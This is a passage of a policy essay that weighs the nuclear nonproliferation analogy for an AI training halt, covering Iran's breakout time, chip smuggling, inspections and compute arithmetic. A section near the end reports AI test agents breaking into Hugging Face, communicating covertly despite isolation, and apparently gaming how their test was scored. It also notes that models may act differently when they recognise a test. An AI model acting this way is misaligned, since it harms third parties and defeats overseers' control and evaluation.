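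Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that nuclear technology has a line between civilian and military uses. Power stations do not need bomb-grade uranium, so a limit on enrichment can still allow civilian power. They find no such line in AI, where a system that helps chemists make a new drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The nuclear line is less sharp than they suggest, because some research reactors have run on highly enriched uranium and some countries extract plutonium for reactor fuel. But the enrichment limit in the Iran deal did allow fuel for power reactors.

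A country that gives up enrichment can also buy reactor fuel from a country that enriches. Under an AI halt, a country could not get stronger models from elsewhere, because no country would be training them. The sums involved are large. Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, put investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7%.

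Supporters of a halt can reply that they want to limit frontier training, not AI in general. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a hospital that relies on a model today could keep it. Users would lose the improvements that larger models would have brought, and that loss would grow with every year of the halt. This reply is weaker as a defense of the breakout proposal, because customers would feel the loss of deleted models at once.

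A precursor can be controlled even if it has wide civilian use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the control of chemical weapons precursors as a strong analogy for governing computing power. Many of those chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, and manufacturers accept declarations and inspections. But the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly lets manufacturers keep making them, so it is a better precedent for monitoring AI training than for stopping it.

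### Whether anyone can withhold the chips

Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Advanced chips come closest to meeting that condition, since the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their production and Nvidia dominates their design. Horowitz and Kahn consider this dominance temporary because Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up. They also expect better algorithms to reduce the need for the best chips. In their view, export controls can delay the spread of a technology but can't prevent it.

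Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the comparison of chips with enriched uranium "a lousy analogy" in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said China could make chips itself. Patel replied that Chinese companies were still buying Nvidia's chips and that their founders complained of having too little computing power. Huang had a commercial interest in the question because he was arguing for the freedom to sell to China.

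Production figures so far support Patel's view. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the output of Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, at less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. David Feith, who advocates export controls, cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 1% to 2% as much as the United States this year. Chinese companies may still catch up, but controls that delayed them by ten years would be very useful to a halt, even if the controls eventually failed.

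Smuggling is better evidence for Horowitz and Kahn. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged a senior vice president of Super Micro Computer, a server maker, and two others. The indictment alleges that they had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion of servers and that at least $510 million worth went to China. The FBI said they forged documents and staged fake equipment to pass audits. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that by November the government had charged 17 people in six such investigations and opened a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company. The government announced no charges against Megaspeed.

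Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how much computing power was smuggled into China through 2025. The first starts from publicly alleged cases, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each one sells, which gives about 700,000. Combining them gives a median of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

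The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter of it, partly by analogy with tax evasion. Customs data give some independent support, because China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

How much a 3% leak matters depends on what makes AI dangerous. If AI becomes dangerous after a fixed amount of training, the leak is enormous. At the speed per chip assumed earlier, 660,000 H100s working together would reach Scher and colleagues' 10^24 FLOP limit in about an hour, although in reality the chips are scattered among many buyers. If the danger comes from being far ahead of everyone else, 3% of the world's computing power is much less alarming.

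The smuggling record is also better evidence about an American embargo than about a joint halt. Epoch AI notes that selling the banned chips is not illegal within China. If China joined an agreement, its police would have a duty to stop the trade. Chips would still be easy to hide, but smugglers could no longer sell them openly in their largest market.

A country can also use chips without possessing them, which is impossible with uranium. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips abroad that Chinese customers rent over the internet. Renting weakens export bans, but a cloud provider can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas Iran has kept its uranium through two bombing campaigns.

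Uranium was harder to withhold than the argument implies. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary for most of the 1960s, expected that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973 and that many others would follow as costs fell. Nuclear weapons spread much more slowly than that. Uranium ore occurs in many countries, and Iran built enrichment plants in secret, so the scarcity of fissile material came as much from treaties, alliances and export controls as from nature. Governments might likewise make chips scarcer than the market would.

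Trained models are the hardest part of AI to control. Once their weights are published, they can spread freely, and Klyman and Piliero point out that users can cheaply remove the safeguards. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) compares published models to encryption software. The United States tried to restrict the export of that software in the 1990s but failed because anyone could copy the code. Gomes expects a ban on access to drive users to unsupervised channels. These are objections to controlling models after release, and they are also reasons to act before training. Klyman and Piliero accept that limits on chips could restrict who builds the leading models, and Gomes would put safeguards in the chips.

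### Strategic value that rises by degrees

Even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while old machine guns and aircraft carriers do not. Horowitz and Kahn cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as evidence of how much possessing a nuclear weapon matters. They group AI with machine guns because its usefulness depends on how well it performs.

Uranium enrichment and stockpile size are continuous quantities, like training compute. Nothing physical changes when enrichment passes 20% or a stockpile passes 25 kg. The IAEA set those thresholds, and regulators could similarly set one at 10^24 FLOP. But the IAEA could work backwards from a bomb, and AI has no agreed end product.

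Continuous value also makes small breaches more tempting. A developer that trains slightly beyond its limit has a better model that it can use or sell immediately, whereas a state that enriches slightly beyond its limit still has no weapon, though it may gain some bargaining power. Klyman and Piliero add that the advantages of AI, unlike those of nuclear weapons, do not level off, so the temptation would persist.

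In his argument with Huang, Patel said there was no key threshold of computing power and that any additional amount helps to train a better model. This is a coherent case for export controls, since withholding any chip would then do some good. It is less useful for a treaty with a trigger, which needs a threshold that parties can be found to have crossed.

Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could bring back a yes-or-no effect if it gave its creator a lasting lead. They call superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven concept, and add that weaker AI would still have strategic value. Their argument is sound for today's models, but it does not answer the case for a halt, because supporters of a halt fear a system that would give such a lead. Their case depends on how likely that system is and how soon it could arrive. Supporters have not yet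 established either, and governments may not recognise such a system until someone has built it.

The disagreement also explains why the critics want different institutions. Horowitz and Kahn prefer standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero prefer rules of conduct, citing the American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea and a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. These arrangements manage abilities that states already have. They suit a technology that improves gradually but would come too late if a single training run could produce a decisive system.

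### What the comparison is good for

Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University defends the nuclear comparison without claiming that the technologies are alike. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), she reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that many use the comparison as a source of concepts and warnings, or to make ambitious proposals conceivable, and that none of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely similar.

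Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a concept adapted from mutual assured destruction, rivals deter a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it. In another analysis, which combines the theories of arms races and patent races, spending on safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. The philosopher Toby Ord warns that even wartime secrecy would leave rivals close behind, noting that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. He therefore rejects plans to postpone safety research until shortly before powerful AI arrives.

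Hatz finds much less support for copying institutions. Most studies of an "IAEA for AI" stress that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules, that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and that AI changes faster than institutions do. They also note that governments share no view of AI's danger comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima.

Her defence works well for breakout time. Even if chips are nothing like uranium, negotiators can ask how much warning a limit provides, as long as someone can estimate it. But the concept's usefulness is not evidence that a treaty based on it would succeed. The 43 works also don't show that writers generally favour the comparison. Hatz included only works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI, so writers who simply dismissed the comparison were less likely to qualify.

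### Who would be bound

Nuclear safeguards and the Iran deal mainly restrained states that did not have the bomb. The United States had earlier offered, in the Baruch Plan of 1946, to let an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities and eventually to give up its own weapons. According to a study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Two decades later, when each superpower was vulnerable to the other, the two wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep nuclear weapons from spreading while keeping their own.

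An AI halt would begin with the leading countries. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%, according to figures cited by Gomes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives a lower figure for China, estimating that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. On either measure, a halt that exempted these two countries would achieve little.

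The closer nuclear precedent is therefore arms control between the superpowers, such as the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Both kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, and neither gave up its lead over the rest of the world. A halt that started with the countries leading in AI would be easier to defend as fair than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it would need fewer signatures at first. But it would be harder to obtain, because no outside power could press the United States and China into it with sanctions, as others pressed Iran.

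China's view of a limit would depend on its form. If the parties froze chip holdings at present levels, the United States would keep about five times as much computing power as China, by the figures Gomes cites, and China could see the freeze as another Baruch Plan. A common ceiling on training runs would apply equally to both countries and restrict the leading one more. According to the study in Hatz's review, the major powers are unlikely to agree to any such limit until they share an understanding of stability in AI and see a benefit in mutual restraint.

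### What states would receive in return

Every agreement of this kind needs something to offer. The table compares the two nuclear bargains with three proposals for AI. Hatz reviews *Chips for Peace* and *NPT+*, among other works.

| Agreement or proposal | What states accept | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No nuclear weapons, and inspections | Peaceful nuclear technology, and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament |
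| 2015 Iran deal | Temporary limits on uranium, centrifuges and research | Relief from nuclear-related sanctions, and a small enrichment programme |
| *Chips for Peace* | Regulation of frontier AI at home, and joint restrictions on supplies to outsiders | A share of the benefits of AI |
| *NPT+* | Limits on the spread of advanced AI, and rules for its use | A share of the benefits of AI |
| Gomes | Chips with built-in monitoring | Subsidised computing for health, farming and education, and regional bodies to check compliance |

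Most countries could forgo frontier training without giving up anything they now do. Gomes cites a count of only 30 countries with public cloud regions that offer the specialised chips. The others would give up the option to do such training later, and they would remain dependent on foreign companies. He therefore wants regional bodies, such as the African Union, to carry out the checks.

The United States and China could not be rewarded in this way, because they already have the chips and the models. Each would mainly gain the other's restraint and a lower risk of catastrophe. If either suspected the other of cheating, it would lose most of its reason to comply. The American withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018 showed that Iran's reward was fragile too.

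Access to strong models would be a cheap and lasting reward, but it would also shorten AI breakout time. Canada made a similar mistake with nuclear technology when it supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful use. India used the reactor to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test.

### The dispute over a right to enrich

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty calls the right to peaceful nuclear energy "inalienable" but does not mention enrichment. Iran reads the article as covering enrichment and points to countries such as Japan and Brazil, which enrich uranium but have no nuclear weapons. U.S. administrations have replied that the treaty grants no specific right to enrich.

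Attempts to restrict the supply of enrichment technology made limited progress. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse enrichment equipment to any state that did not already have a full-scale, working plant. The Nuclear Suppliers Group debated the proposal for seven years, then adopted a list of conditions instead of a ban. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment in its 2009 agreement with the United States, but few countries have followed it.

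Negotiators with Iran made progress by leaving open whether it had a right to enrich uranium. When they signed the November 2013 interim deal, Iran's president said the other powers had recognised this right, and the American secretary of state, John Kerry, said they had not. The 2015 deal allowed limited enrichment without resolving the legal question. In the 2025 talks, the United States demanded that Iran stop enriching altogether, and Iran refused.

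Iran had little practical need to enrich its own fuel, since Russia supplied it for Bushehr, the country's only completed power reactor. Its leaders defended enrichment as a matter of independence and equal treatment. Frontier training has far more civilian value, so governments would have stronger grounds to claim a right to it, such as medical research or models in their own languages. The compute thresholds in the draft by Scher and colleagues would at least set an explicit limit on training, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not do for enrichment.

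## Whether capacity is enough without proof of intent

By American estimates, Iran could have made the uranium for a bomb in about a week at any time from March 2022 to June 2025, but it did not. Critics of breakout time take this as a sign that ability alone is weak evidence of danger. Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson wrote for the Arms Control Association in 2020 that breakout measures "technical capacity and capability, not intent". Every country has a breakout time, including many that nobody suspects of wanting a bomb. Whether a government builds one depends on the threats it perceives and what it expects to gain or lose, which can't be determined by counting its centrifuges.

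Iran's earlier record also supports the view that capacity alone is not enough. Crisis Group notes that Iran's breakout time was under six months for the four years before March 2015, and no weapon followed. In 2020, after the estimated breakout time had fallen from a year to between three and six months, the US State Department still found no sign that Iran was working on a weapon or had decided to.

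Davenport and Masterson also worry about how governments respond to breakout estimates. A short breakout time suggests that other countries must act before a state has enough uranium for one bomb. That can make an air strike look necessary, and a strike may convince the state that it needs a bomb to prevent another. They would still keep the caps on uranium and centrifuges, but would add sanctions relief, investment and talks on regional security to influence what Iran's leaders want as well as what they can do. Their objection therefore applies much more to an emergency response to capacity than to an agreed cap.

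### What American intelligence concluded about Iran

In May 2005, the US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Treverton's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (2013), a case study published by the CIA, describes how they changed their minds two and a half years later. A draft from June 2007 largely repeated the earlier view. New information then led the agencies to re-examine everything, including whether Iran had planted the new information. The final estimate opened with a high-confidence judgement that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. It added, with moderate-to-high confidence, that Iran was at least keeping the option open.

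A footnote in the estimate defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret uranium work, excluding the declared enrichment plants. The forecast of when Iran could make enough highly enriched uranium had barely changed. But the opening clause got most of the attention. President Bush complained that support for new sanctions faded, and Goodman and Bowen (2008), in *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"*, thought the finding had removed any grounds for military action for the foreseeable future. Treverton faults the estimate's summary for never explaining that Iran's progress depended on accumulating fissile material, since designing the weapon was easier.

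In March 2025, US intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003, according to *US intelligence says Iran not building nuclear bomb* (Tollast, 2025). They thought pressure on him to reauthorise it had probably grown. In the same assessment, quoted by the Iran Times (2025), they wrote that Iran's decades-old taboo on discussing nuclear weapons in public was eroding.

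The evidence became less clear after Khamenei's death in the first strikes of the 2026 war. In written testimony that March, Tulsi Gabbard (2026), then the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the June 2025 bombing, and that the agencies were watching for signs of whether its leaders would authorise a weapons programme. She left both points out of her speech to the senators, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), and said that Iran had been trying to recover from severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure. Both statements can be true, because a state can clear rubble without rebuilding centrifuge halls, but they leave different impressions.

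By July, the agencies believed that the new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, was more interested in a nuclear weapon than his father had been, according to a New York Times report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*. Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) went further, reporting that he was seeking a warhead for a long-range missile. A trigger based on intent would have to distinguish greater interest in a weapon from pursuit of one, and press accounts of secret assessments cannot establish which is true.

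| Date | Iran's capacity | US judgement of its intentions |
|---|---|---|
| May 2005 | Enough fissile material for a weapon by the end of the decade, if progress sped up | Determined to develop nuclear weapons |
| November 2007 | Enough highly enriched uranium probably between 2010 and 2015 | Weapons work halted in 2003; current intentions unknown |
| February 2016 | Breakout time of about a year; no insurmountable technical barriers to a weapon | No indication that Iran meant to build one |
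| March 2025 | Breakout time of about a week | Not building a weapon; programme not reauthorised |
| March 2026 | Known enrichment plants wrecked, with no effort to rebuild | Position of the new leadership unclear |
| July 2026 | Not verified by inspectors | New leader reportedly more interested in a weapon than his father |

Iran's capacity and intent changed separately. Between 2005 and 2007, the judgement of its intent reversed while the forecast of its capacity hardly moved. Between 2016 and 2025, breakout time fell from a year to a week without a reported decision to build a bomb. After June 2025, Iran lost most of its known enrichment capacity, and its leader's reported interest in a weapon grew. Davenport and Masterson are therefore right that breakout time is a poor guide to what a government has decided.

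### The dispute over an imminent threat

Intent also matters in law. The UN Charter allows a state to defend itself if an armed attack occurs, and many governments accept a right to strike first when an attack is imminent. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 argued for adapting the idea of imminence to the capabilities and objectives of modern adversaries. A broad reading of that argument almost makes capacity enough to justify a strike when the adversary is hostile.

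President Trump made a narrower claim about the 2026 war, telling congressional leaders on 4 March that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon if the United States had not attacked within two weeks (TIME, 2026). *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026), written by Davenport for the Arms Control Association, concludes that they did not. Neither Trump nor Netanyahu had presented evidence of work on a weapon. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said his agency saw no structured programme to make one, and answered "no" when CNN asked whether Iran had been days or weeks from a bomb.

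Davenport adds that Iran would have needed longer to build a weapon in February 2026 than before the first strikes, when it could have produced enough uranium for several bombs within a week and probably built warheads within six months. American officials gave other reasons for the war. One called Iran's nuclear ambition the ultimate threat but its conventional missiles the short-term one. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Israel was about to attack and that Iran would have responded by striking American forces.

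Zeale (2026) reports that at the Senate hearing in March, Gabbard said the president, not the intelligence agencies, decides what counts as an imminent threat. When she told Senator Jon Ossoff that only the president could determine what was a threat, he replied, "False." On her view, the government that wants to use force also decides whether the condition for using it is met. A treaty that let one powerful member decide what counts as a threat would have the same defect.

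Ploughshares' *Military Action Will Not Solve the Challenge of Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) finds no imminent threat before either round of strikes. The public evidence supports this, if imminence means that an attack or a finished weapon is close. That evidence was stronger in June 2025, when inspectors still had access to the enrichment plants. In February 2026 they did not, so the lack of evidence of a threat meant less.

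The law on imminence restricts the use of force without consent, but states can still agree to a response based on capacity alone. Iran did so in 2015 when it accepted a cap on its uranium stockpile, and no one had to prove what it intended to do with more. Countries that joined an AI agreement could likewise consent to halt training at a fixed threshold. But if they used force against a country that had refused to join, they would face the same dispute over imminence.

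### Iraq's aluminium tubes

Iraq is the main warning against acting on a suspected precursor. In 2001, American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA concluded that they were for the rotors of uranium centrifuges. Centrifuge experts at the US Department of Energy disagreed, because the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick to make good rotors. The experts also noted that the tubes closely matched the casings of an 81-millimetre artillery rocket that Iraq already made. The national intelligence estimate of October 2002 adopted the CIA's reading but recorded dissents from the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau.

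Inspectors returned to Iraq that November and investigated the purchases. On 7 March 2003, the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq intended the tubes for anything but rockets, and no sign that it had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which the US government sent to look for the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. A presidential commission found the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, as Treverton recounts.

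The aluminium tubes were a much weaker sign than enriched uranium. A state that enriches uranium to 60% is close to having weapons-grade material, whatever it intends, but a tube may have nothing to do with a nuclear programme. AI chips fall between the two. A large cluster can train a frontier model, but it can also run existing models for customers or simulate the weather, and the building looks the same from outside in each case.

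Beliefs about intent were part of the mistake in Iraq, so the case doesn't show that governments should have waited for proof of intent. Saddam Hussein had run a secret bomb programme before 1991, and analysts who assumed he wanted another one interpreted ambiguous purchases as signs of it. Inspectors corrected the error before the invasion by examining the tubes and the factories. The failure of 2003 is therefore a strong argument for inspecting a suspected precursor before using force, but it gives only weak grounds for leaving precursors unrestricted.

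### Why governments may not be able to wait for intent

Supporters of acting on capacity reply that governments rarely learn about intent in time. American agencies took nearly four years to discover that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, and they might have taken as long to discover a restart. According to Treverton, they were not sure they would notice one quickly. Intent is especially easy to hide when few people know of the decision and the work fits in ordinary laboratories.

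Intent can also change faster than capacity. The 2007 estimate said that only a political decision would keep Iran from eventually producing nuclear weapons, and that such a decision was "inherently reversible". In an earlier estimate, from 1974, American agencies had no doubt that Iran would follow if other countries developed nuclear weapons and the shah was still alive in the mid-1980s. He lost power in 1979 and died the following year, so the forecast no longer applied.

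Iran's 2026 succession is a more recent example. Ali Khamenei had declared nuclear weapons forbidden under Islam, and Iranian diplomats cited his ruling for more than twenty years. According to Sözcü's Turkish report *ABD'nin başlattığı savaş, kabusunu gerçeğe dönüştürüyor*, by mid-November 2026 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, had called for a review of Iran's defence doctrine and described leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an unavoidable necessity. This was not a final decision, and Mojtaba Khamenei had not said publicly whether his father's position still held. Any 60% uranium that survived the bombing was as usable as before, but a government that had relied on the father's restraint would have had to reassess Iran within months.

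Proof of intent may also come too late. Enriching uranium to 90% would be close to conclusive, since Iran has no civilian need for it, but with a breakout time of a week, Iran could have enough material for a bomb almost as soon as the proof appeared. The IAEA's rules avoid this problem because they do not depend on intent.

This reply justifies limits on precursors and inspections to verify compliance. It is much less persuasive as a defence of bombing, because attacking a state can change its intentions. Davenport and Masterson predicted that risk in 2020. The second-hand reports about Mojtaba Khamenei fit their prediction, but he might have favoured a bomb even without the war.

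### What takes the place of intent in AI

Misuse of AI, such as using a model to make a biological weapon, requires a person who means harm. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer can't reliably stop it, can happen even if the developer means no harm.

An incident in July 2026 showed that serious harm can occur without such a developer. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report. In a separate investigation published the same month, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from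 one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. METR also found that about 700 of them had joined the attack, and judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI did not intend to attack Hugging Face and did not know at first that it had, so an inspector would have learned nothing useful from an honest statement of its intentions beforehand. The incident is weaker evidence about more extreme dangers, because the agents were in a hacking test and extended their assigned work in a harmful way. It does not show that a model would try to escape human control in ordinary use.

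The objection that capacity is not enough without proof of intent is much weaker when the risk is losing control of an AI system. Iran's short breakout time did not lead to a bomb because its leaders would first have had to order one, and for years they apparently chose not to. An AI system that went out of control could cause harm without such an order. Safety regulators already act without asking about motive. Aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 because it was dangerous, without having to show that Boeing intended harm. But they acted after two crashes, and supporters of an AI halt want to act before any accident.

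The objection still has force for misuse. A model that could help make a virus harms nobody until someone asks for that help, and a developer can refuse such requests, check who its customers are and close accounts. Those measures target people who mean harm and leave other users alone, so they are a better first response than stopping all training. They fail once the model's weights are public, because the developer can no longer refuse anyone, and with enough users it is reasonable to assume that some mean harm. The case for acting on capacity alone is then nearly as strong as it is for loss of control, but it supports withholding the weights more than halting training.

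Ability is not enough for loss of control either. A model must also have some tendency to exceed its instructions and an opportunity to do so. Evidence about this tendency is in some respects better than evidence about a foreign leader's plans, because a developer can run the same test thousands of times and read what the model wrote. But a model may behave differently when it can recognise a test, and further training can change its tendencies, just as a succession changed Iran's leadership. Even in July's incident, about 500 agents did not join the attack. Testers would have to estimate how often a model misbehaves and in what circumstances, and a few clean results would not show that it is safe.

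### Inspection first, with a halt on stronger evidence

Governments could inspect when a precursor appears and halt only on stronger evidence, a middle course between acting on capacity alone and waiting for proof of intent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Iran Negotiations Cannot Be Based on "Breakout" Alone* (2014) took a similar position. It accepted limits on Iran's nuclear capacity but argued that thorough inspections would reveal a decision to build a weapon almost at once, and that the remaining steps would take considerable time. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues would use compute thresholds for AI in much the same way.

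Under an AI agreement, a developer would have to declare any training run above a set size, admit inspectors and show them the test results. If it refused or could not account for its chips, it would be presumed to have broken the rules unless it could prove otherwise. It would have to halt training if it could not rebut that presumption, if repeated tests showed the model exceeding its instructions, or if an incident like July's showed that the controls did not work.

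The IAEA's significant quantity and OpenAI's pause on Astra both rest on a danger that nobody could rule out. According to the 2007 estimate on Iran, intelligence analysts use "we cannot rule out" for an unlikely or remote event with serious consequences. That standard is sensible for sending inspectors, because an inspection does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. Applying it to a long halt would stop a great deal of harmless work, because developers can rarely rule out a remote danger.

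Requiring stronger evidence for a halt than for an inspection would reduce false alarms that stop useful research. Governments could also set the inspection threshold low, since crossing it would not be an accusation. In Iraq, inspecting first produced the right answer about the aluminum tubes, though the governments that went to war did not accept it.

Iraq also shows the danger of shifting the burden of proof. In 2002 the Security Council required Iraq to account for its weapons programmes, and Iraq delivered a declaration of about 12,000 pages. The American government rejected it as incomplete, although the nuclear programme it was looking for no longer existed. A state accused of diverting uranium can often clear itself by showing inspectors the uranium. An AI developer can show how many chips it has and what they are running, but no accepted test can show that a new model is safe. If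 the rules required that proof, an inspection would in practice halt training.

The approach also depends on access. In March 2026, an analyst at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation said accurate information about Iran's programme was "scant" without IAEA monitoring. The almost immediate warning the Center had expected in 2014 was no longer available.

Inspection also takes time, during which training may continue. In the 24 days that the Iran deal allowed for settling a dispute over access, 100,000 H100 chips running at the speed assumed earlier could perform about 8 × 10^25 operations, some 80 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Governments could prevent this by requiring the developer to suspend the run while inspectors work. If an hour on one chip costs two dollars, an innocent developer would lose about $115 million of computing time,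 which is a serious loss, but governments could repay it. Compensation could not have reversed the invasion of Iraq, so a temporary suspension can reasonably rest on weaker evidence than a war.

A graduated response is safe only if the permitted AI is far enough from dangerous AI to leave time for it. With a breakout time of one year, a 24-day inquiry would take about 7% of the warning time. With a breakout time of a week, as in Iran in 2025, enough uranium for a bomb could be ready more than two weeks before the inquiry ended. Governments that want stronger evidence before they order a halt therefore need stricter limits from the start.

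## Whether the distance to dangerous AI can be measured

Before governments could count on a year of warning about AI, someone would have to estimate how long a capable team needs to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. Analysts could estimate the equivalent time for Iran because they had a unit (kilograms of uranium-235), a rate (how much enrichment its centrifuges could do in a year) and an end point (enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb), but their estimates still sometimes differed by a factor of two. For AI, the obvious unit changes in value every year, the best-known measure of progress has reached the limits of its test, and experts disagree on the end point.

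### How long a training run takes

Training compute is a natural unit because anyone who knows how many chips a developer has can convert it into time. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes:

10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

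With 100,000 chips, the training run takes about 29 days. Analysts calculate breakout time for uranium the same way, dividing the separative work needed for one bomb by the rate at which the centrifuges can do it. But the work needed for a bomb stays the same from year to year, whereas AI developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute, a gain researchers call algorithmic efficiency. The table shows how long a run with the same result would take after one year of progress, at several estimated rates.

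| Reduction in compute after one year | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 290 days | 29 days |
| 3 times | 96 days | 10 days |
| 6 times | 48 days | 5 days |
| 16 times | 18 days | 2 days |
| 60 times | 5 days | 12 hours |

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper that covered mainly pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 review, lists three estimates close to it, including a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

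The sixfold rate is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, including models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that ability depends on compute as follows:

C = k · ln(F) + b

C is a model's ability, F is its training compute, k is how much ability improves with more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same methods gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach the same ability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), which is about six.

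The estimate is very sensitive to k. Meta's LLaMA and LLaMA 2 model families imply annual gains of fivefold and fourfold, but LLaMA 3.1 implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the last result but found no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. When they looked at the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

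The two highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. For each level of ability, the post draws a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The median of these lines gives a sixteenfold gain a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives sixtyfold. The post forecasts about twentyfold for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between twofold and two-hundredfold.

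These estimates differ partly because MIRI includes post-training, the further training that developers give a model after pre-training, while the 2024 paper mostly leaves it out. A team breaking an agreement would use every method available, so MIRI's broader measure is more relevant to a breakout estimate. But it measures how fast developers catch up with an ability that someone else has already reached. If governments destroyed GPT-6, a rogue team could rebuild something like it at that rate, but would have to work out for itself how to build anything more powerful. All the estimates also come from years when companies were spending heavily on this research, which a halt would ban.

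Algorithmic progress weakens a fixed compute limit over time. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a training run below the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in the treaty by Scher and colleagues could match one of today's 10^26 FLOP runs after about 50 months. This would take about 31 months at sixfold a year, or 20 months at sixteenfold. A ban on research should slow this progress, but nobody has estimated by how much.

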